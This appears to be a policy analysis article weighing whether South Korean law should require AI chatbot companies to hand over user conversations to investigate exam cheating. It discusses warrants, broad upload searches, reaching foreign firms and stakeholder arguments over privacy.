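Investigators currently need a court warrant to obtain the content of conversations. Lim mentions a government request but no judge. The law could still require a warrant and penalise companies that ignore one. That would add little for Korean companies, which already have to obey warrants. The law would change much more if it let officials demand conversations without a warrant.

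A legal duty to hand over conversations would probably lead to a constitutional challenge. In 2022 South Korea's Constitutional Court reviewed a law that let phone companies give investigators a subscriber's name and number on request. The court held that this needed no warrant because the companies were free to refuse, although it faulted the law for not requiring anyone to tell the subscriber afterwards. The government would struggle to defend a disclosure duty with the same reasoning, because companies could no longer refuse and conversations are far more private than a name and number.

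### Searching all users or answering about a suspect

Lim's phrase "cases of illegal requests" suggests that companies would have to find the cases themselves. The companies' existing promise covers only people whom the authorities already suspect. Lawmakers drafting a bill would have to choose between these approaches or combine them.

| What the law could require | What the company would do | Main weakness |
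|---|---|---|
| Answer about a suspect | Look up one person's account | Does not find cheats whom nobody suspects |
| Report every matching upload | Search all uploads for exam questions and send the results to the authorities | Exposes innocent users to investigators |
| Preserve matching uploads | Search all uploads, keep the matches and release them only under a warrant | Still involves a search of everyone, and stores data that users may want deleted |

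American police have done something like the broad search using reverse keyword warrants, which order a search engine to identify everyone who looked up particular words. After a 2020 arson attack that killed five people, police in Denver obtained one to find anyone who had searched for the address of the house. Colorado's supreme court allowed the evidence in 2023. A judge had approved that search, and the crime was murder. A duty to run similar searches for hundreds of exams a year, without a judge's approval, would be much harder to justify.

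Preserving the matches is a reasonable compromise for the CSAT. It would stop evidence from disappearing before investigators had a suspect, and a judge would still decide who could see it. For less important exams, a duty to answer requests about named suspects is probably enough.

### Reaching companies abroad

A Korean law can cover a company in California, but the government also needs a way to enforce it. A separate plan for a law to protect users of AI services shows how it might do so. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) reports that the media regulator's research group proposes applying the law to foreign companies, requiring them to appoint agents in South Korea, and imposing fines linked to companies' revenue for certain violations. The plan concerns problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots, not exams, but a disclosure duty could use the same tools.

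A company's agent in Seoul can receive an order, and a fine can make refusal expensive. But if the US restriction on giving message content to foreign governments covers chatbot conversations, the company could still break American law by complying.

The United States can lift this restriction for countries that sign an agreement with it, as Britain and Australia have done. South Korea had no such agreement as of late 2025. The British agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Obstruction of official duties by deception would qualify, since its maximum is five years. But American law requires each order under these agreements to identify a specific person, account or device. An agreement would therefore help with named suspects but would not support a search of everyone's uploads.

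### The arguments over compulsion

Lee justifies tougher measures by arguing that open exams play a large part in distributing opportunities in South Korea, so cheating with AI damages trust across society. Supporters of a legal duty conclude that an exam's fairness should not depend on which companies choose to help. Under a voluntary arrangement, a cheater can use a service that has not agreed to help. A duty would bind every company within the law's reach, and a company that handed over records could tell its users that it had no choice.

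These are good reasons for a law, but they do not settle how broad it should be. People also ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and may stop if they think officials can easily obtain the conversations. Limiting the duty to uploads that match exam questions during exam hours would address much of this concern, although the company would still have to search everyone's uploads to find the matches. The limit also may not last, since Lee went from one exam to all exams within days.

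The coverage quotes no privacy body or lawyers' group on the duty to disclose records. The closest privacy objection is to keeping internet logs longer. 정 reports warnings that storing so much personal data would be a burden and that the data could leak. Preserved AI conversations could leak too, and they would reveal more about each person than logs do.

Some lawyers want AI companies to keep more records, for reasons unrelated to exams. At a 30 November public discussion of the user protection law, the lawyer Kim Ha-na called for a duty to preserve conversations and a right for users to see them, so that families could prove their case when a chatbot had harmed someone. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor, asked for a legal duty to keep logs and technical documents needed in criminal investigations. Neither proposal would by itself let the government read conversations on demand.

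Industry speakers at the same event worried about overlapping rules. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, wanted companies to try self-regulation first, with legislation only where that fell short. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that a service provider could become responsible for technical features it cannot change. A disclosure duty would raise a similar problem, because many Korean apps send their users' questions to another company's model. The app may know who the user is while the model's developer sees only the question, so lawmakers would have to specify which company must hand over records.

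Kwon Eun-jung, the law professor who leads the research group, accepted the concern about overlap and said the new law would need precise rules on how it fits with existing laws. She also argued that a separate law for each problem could burden companies without protecting users properly. Her argument is a reason to put any disclosure duty into a general law on AI services, but that would take longer. Shin expected the ministries to take years just to agree among themselves, and the next CSAT is less than a year away.
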